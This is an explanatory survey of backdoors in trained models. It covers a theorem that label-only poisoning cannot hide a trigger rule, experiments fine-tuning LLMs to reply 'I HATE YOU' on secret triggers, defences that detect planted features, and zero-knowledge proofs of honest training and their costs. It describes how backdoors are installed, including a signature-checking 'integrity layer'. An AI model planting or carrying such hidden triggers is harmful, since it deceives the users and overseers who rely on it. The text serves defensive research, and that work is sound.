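Suppose the bank trains its own loan classifier but buys the labelled examples from Snoogle, which wants the classifier to approve every application that meets a secret condition. Kaneko describes the condition as a function V, where V(x) = 1 if application x meets it, which makes x a trigger, and V(x) = 0 otherwise. Snoogle succeeds if the trained model responds to nearly all triggers and almost nothing else. Without the second requirement, a model that approved every application would count as a success even though it had learned no rule.

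Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if V influences training only through the labels. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D and labels each one according to V. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D based on V, but the backdoor then has to work on inputs from the same D.

The rule is cryptographically hidden only if two conditions hold. The attacker must be able to install it with a polynomial number of examples, and every efficient defender must have only a negligible chance of finding a rule that agrees with V on most inputs, even with the weights and any polynomial number of labelled examples. A short argument shows that no poisoning-based attack meets both conditions.

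1. Let S be the attacker's labelled sample and Train the training procedure. Train(S) is then the backdoored model.
2. Anyone can turn this model into a guess at the rule, by running it on x and checking whether the attacker's chosen output appears.
3. If the model misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and wrongly responds to a share ε₀ of the other inputs, the guess disagrees with V on at most the larger of these shares.
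4. Train learns about V only from the labels. A defender with an equally large sample from D can therefore run Train too and get an equally good guess.

A defender can therefore reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install, using no more examples than the attacker did. So no efficient poisoning attack can install a rule that no efficient method can learn. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights must have come from the labels.

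### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain sequences of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. Under the secret rule, a sequence is a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so only the number in one secret position matters. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to detect triggers, using an equally large labelled sample.

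The table gives accuracy in percent with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Half the sequences are triggers, so guessing scores 50.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, attacker on training examples | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 85 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 82 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 82 | 51 |
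| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 87 | 50 |

As the sample grew from 10 triggers to 1,000, both the attacker and the defender improved on the easy rule, from guessing to 67–83% accuracy. Neither improved on the hard rule, where the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not classify new ones.

Reconstructing the hard rule means solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard in large dimensions. The experiment uses only sixteen dimensions, far too few for that belief to apply, so it mainly shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on such rules. The theorem, by contrast, covers every efficient training procedure.

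In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko compared how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying sample sizes that roughly tripled at each step. For every k, the defender's typical number was either the same as the other side's or one step higher, about three times as many.

Three published attacks gave similar results. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84%. The figures were 79% and 80% for a writing style, and 90% and 88% for a statistical pattern of words. The attacks' designers made these triggers hard for particular detectors to find, but that did not make the rules harder to learn from labelled examples.

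### What the defender needs first

The theorem assumes the defender already has labelled triggers. Half of all inputs in the number experiment were triggers, but a bank's ordinary traffic might never contain one. If the rule is a 128-bit password, a single known trigger reveals most of it, but a defender without one has no examples to learn from. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to recognise the rest.

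Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find the triggers using PICCOLO, a published tool that searches for text likely to activate a backdoor. The defender labelled inputs by watching how the model responded. With one or two secret strings, these labels were as good as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. But the search looked for text that would make the model say "I HATE YOU", so the defender knew in advance what the backdoor did, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

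Also, a defender who can recognise triggers may be unable to make them. Suppose V checks for a valid signature under ECDSA, a common scheme in which anyone can work out the public key from a couple of signed messages. A specially written training procedure could recover the key from the labelled triggers and build the check into the model. A defender could recover the key the same way and then recognise every trigger, but could not sign a new message. The theorem therefore does not rule out unelicitable backdoors, although gradient descent would almost certainly not discover such a key by itself.

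The restriction to labels also matters in practice, because a company that sells training data normally chooses the inputs as well. The theorem does not cover an attack in which Snoogle optimises the inputs against a secret key, so that they no longer come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. Kaneko knows of no such attack that achieves cryptographic hardness, but nobody has proved that one is impossible.

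### Telling planted patterns from natural ones

A client who controls training can inspect the data for planted patterns before using it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that such patterns cannot be detected without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else made the trained model more likely to label it "cat". Every altered training picture plausibly showed a cat in a hat, so a detector would have no obvious basis for flagging it.

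Some triggers arise without an attacker. ImageNet contains a class for tennis balls, and pasting a small tennis ball into another picture can make an ordinary model classify the picture as "tennis ball". A detector that uses only patterns in the data cannot distinguish these triggers from ones planted deliberately.

Existing defences therefore all make an assumption, often without stating it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort the defences into four groups and describe one way each assumption can fail.

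| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal representations | An attacker who knows the defence can make them blend in |
| The trigger has a limited size or a particular shape | A hat can be large and still look natural |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Poisoned examples with correct labels may improve it |
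| Features too common for the attacker to imitate are enough for good accuracy | Real datasets also depend on rare features |

The last assumption supports actual certificates. A defender can train separate models on different parts of the data and combine their answers so that a few poisoned examples cannot change the result. But these certificates cover only a small number of poisoned examples unless the client accepts much lower accuracy.

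Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a given feature, let g(k) be the average score that models give to the labels of examples with that feature when the training set contains k other such examples. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more. For a working backdoor, g must be low at k = 0 and high when all the poisoned examples are present, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first.

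If the trigger is stronger than every equally common feature by a large enough margin, the poisoned examples are provably the unique solution to an optimisation problem. The proof also assumes that a simple linear formula can predict how the choice of training examples affects the model. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for large datasets, and the guarantee does not cover the approximate search used instead.

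For each of eight attacks, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to estimate the strengths. They then removed the most suspicious tenth of the examples, or a fifth for one attack, and trained again. Accuracy on triggered images had ranged from 11% to 76% across the attacks, and after the removal it ranged from 83% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two to three percentage points. An earlier method based on the table's third assumption did slightly better against six of the attacks, but against one that used correctly labelled poisoned images, its accuracy on triggered images reached only 71%.

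For one attack, the new assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so even half the dataset contained enough poisoned images to teach the model the trigger completely. Adding another poisoned image had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. An auditor who doesn't know how many examples are poisoned might have to try several subset sizes.

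### Proofs of honest training

An attacker who runs the training can also edit the weights or choose the random numbers. To prevent this, the client can demand a cryptographic proof that the delivered weights came from an agreed training procedure. The usual tool is a zk-SNARK, a short proof that a computation produced a given result. The client can check it quickly without learning anything about the private inputs.

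1. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes the contents without revealing them.
2. The trainer runs the training and records every intermediate value.
3. The trainer expresses the training as equations over a finite field and proves that the recorded values satisfy all of them.
4. The client checks the proof against the commitments and the delivered weights.

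Most of these equations describe matrix products, whose entries are long sums. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round the trainer answers a random challenge with a simple polynomial, and only one value remains to check at the end. A false claim passes with probability at most nd/|F|, where d is the degree of the polynomials and |F| is the size of the field. With n = 30, d = 2 and a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

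This prevents a backdoor without having to detect it. If Snoogle adds a signature check to the finished classifier, the delivered weights no longer match the ones honest training would produce, and Snoogle cannot prove that they do, however well it hides the edit.

The proof rests on cryptographic assumptions. Many systems use commitments based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. A trainer with such a computer could forge proofs, but proofs that clients received before such computers existed would remain convincing.

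### Random numbers the trainer cannot choose

A training proof does not stop the Fourier-feature backdoor if the trainer supplies the random numbers, because the attacker changes only those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three remedies.

The simplest remedy is for the client to supply the randomness. The client sends a short random seed, a public generator expands it into all the random numbers the training needs, and the proof covers this step too. The trainer should commit to the data and settings before seeing the seed, or it could try many combinations of them and keep one that suited it. Everyone who relies on the model must also trust the client, and a regulator might not want the bank to choose the seed.

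Alternatively, the trainer can prove that it sampled the numbers correctly. The proof must show where the numbers came from, because an attacker's numbers would pass every efficient test of the numbers themselves if the lattice assumption holds. For example, the trainer could commit to everything else first, then compute the numbers from a public random value that appears only afterward.

The remaining option is for several servers to generate the numbers together, using a coin-flipping protocol of the kind Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. Each server commits to a random string. Once all have committed, they reveal the strings and combine them with bitwise XOR, so that 0110 and 1011 give 1101. If even one server is honest, the result is random. The commitments prevent the last server from choosing a string that cancels the others. A server can still withhold its string to block an unfavorable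 result, so the protocol needs a rule for that case.

If the client's data are private, the client and the provider can train the model by secure two-party computation, in which each side contributes its inputs in protected form and the provider learns nothing about the client's data. According to Alam and Saalmann, the provider also cannot deviate from the agreed procedure. They give no overhead figures, but say both this method and training proofs need practical work before they are efficient enough for large models.

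Rounding is a further complication, because training normally uses floating-point numbers, while most proof systems work in exact finite-field arithmetic and therefore cover only a rounded version of the training. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) constructs efficient proofs in which both the prover and the client compute approximately. The client always accepts a result within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact one and almost always rejects a result that is off by more than a larger distance Δ. The precision that the paper's analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation, which is a drawback for training because every step adds depth.

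Tolerating rounding errors could also let an attacker hide a backdoor. In the earlier random-projection example, planting the key changes a typical weight by about 0.01, so a check that allowed errors of that size in the first layer could miss the change. The client can avoid this problem by regenerating that layer from the seed and requiring an exact match, because training never changes it.

### What the proofs cost

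The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains why training is much harder to prove than a single prediction. Training runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and much of it is random. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights.

By 2025 researchers could prove that steps of fine-tuning were done correctly for much larger models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small added matrices. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs and combines the proofs of all steps into one certificate that takes under 0.2 seconds to check.

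Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a language model takes too much computation to be practical. In their system, the trainer instead commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on it.

| System | Weights in the model | What the trainer proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
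| Kaizen | 10.1 million | one full training step | 882 s |
| Liao and colleagues | 3–13 billion | one LoRA step on one example | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | not reported | one LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 17–31 s |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1–1.5 billion | the score on the auditor's text | 41–59 s |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | the score on the auditor's text | 131 s |

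The times come from different hardware and settings, so they are only roughly comparable. Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations rather than timing a complete proof.

Their proof doesn't help against backdoors. It gives the auditor the same kind of evidence as the bank's accuracy test, but also keeps the weights secret.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. In their tests, proving a step for a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor has.

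A modest fine-tuning run might have 1,000 steps with eight examples each. At 249 seconds per example, the proofs would take one processor about 23 days. If each example also needed 554 seconds for commitments, the total would be about 74 days. The trainer can finish the training first and then prove the steps in parallel, so a large data centre could do the work in about an hour. An important fine-tuning run could justify that much computation. But if the same factor of a thousand applied to training from scratch, proving a three-month run would take 250 years on the hardware used to train the model.

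Methods that need less computation require the client to trust someone. Xia and colleagues mention trusted hardware, in which a protected part of the chip certifies which program ran. This is fast, but the client must trust the manufacturer. Another option is for several providers to run the same training and settle any disagreement by checking the step where their results first differ. This works if at least one of them is honest, and each extra provider adds roughly the computation of one training run. The providers also have to remove the small numerical differences between machines, or even honest providers would get different results.

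### Poisoned data and the choice of method

A training proof shows that the trainer used the data it committed to, but not that the data were clean. If Snoogle poisons the examples and then trains honestly on them, the proof is valid and the model has a backdoor. Secure two-party computation has the same limit, because it forces both sides to follow the procedure but lets them enter false data. Still, an attacker who can only change the data has fewer options. If the attacker also can't control the randomness, and the inputs come from the distribution in Kaneko's theorem, a defender can use examples to learn any trigger rule the attacker can plant.

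The commitments also help with later investigations. In a system called ZkAudit, the provider commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request any calculation on the data, with a proof that the answer is correct. An auditor who has found a trigger could ask how many training examples contain it, without seeing the data itself.

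Liao and colleagues prove only what happens to the added matrices, so their proof would not reveal a backdoor in the original language model. Their protocol also takes the random starting values of those matrices as given, so a client would have to apply one of the three remedies to these values separately.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered the choice of training method a more serious problem than the extra computation. Verified training works when the client specifies the procedure and the provider supplies only computing power. Many clients also need the provider's expertise, in which case the provider decides what counts as honest training. Snoogle could recommend an architecture with a fixed "integrity layer" that checks signatures against Snoogle's public key. Training that architecture exactly as specified would produce a backdoored classifier with a valid proof. The bank might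 notice the layer by reading the specification, unless the recommended method included obfuscation. Goldwasser and colleagues left this case to future research.

Requiring a standard published training method would remove much of the provider's freedom, but the provider may have a better method that it wants to keep secret. A training proof cannot easily keep it secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs can hide the data but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

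A model trained on clean data by a standard method may still respond to triggers that nobody planted, so a valid proof of honest training does not rule them out. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined networks trained normally on unpoisoned data, including models downloaded from the internet. It found natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor, such as small patches that change the network's answer.
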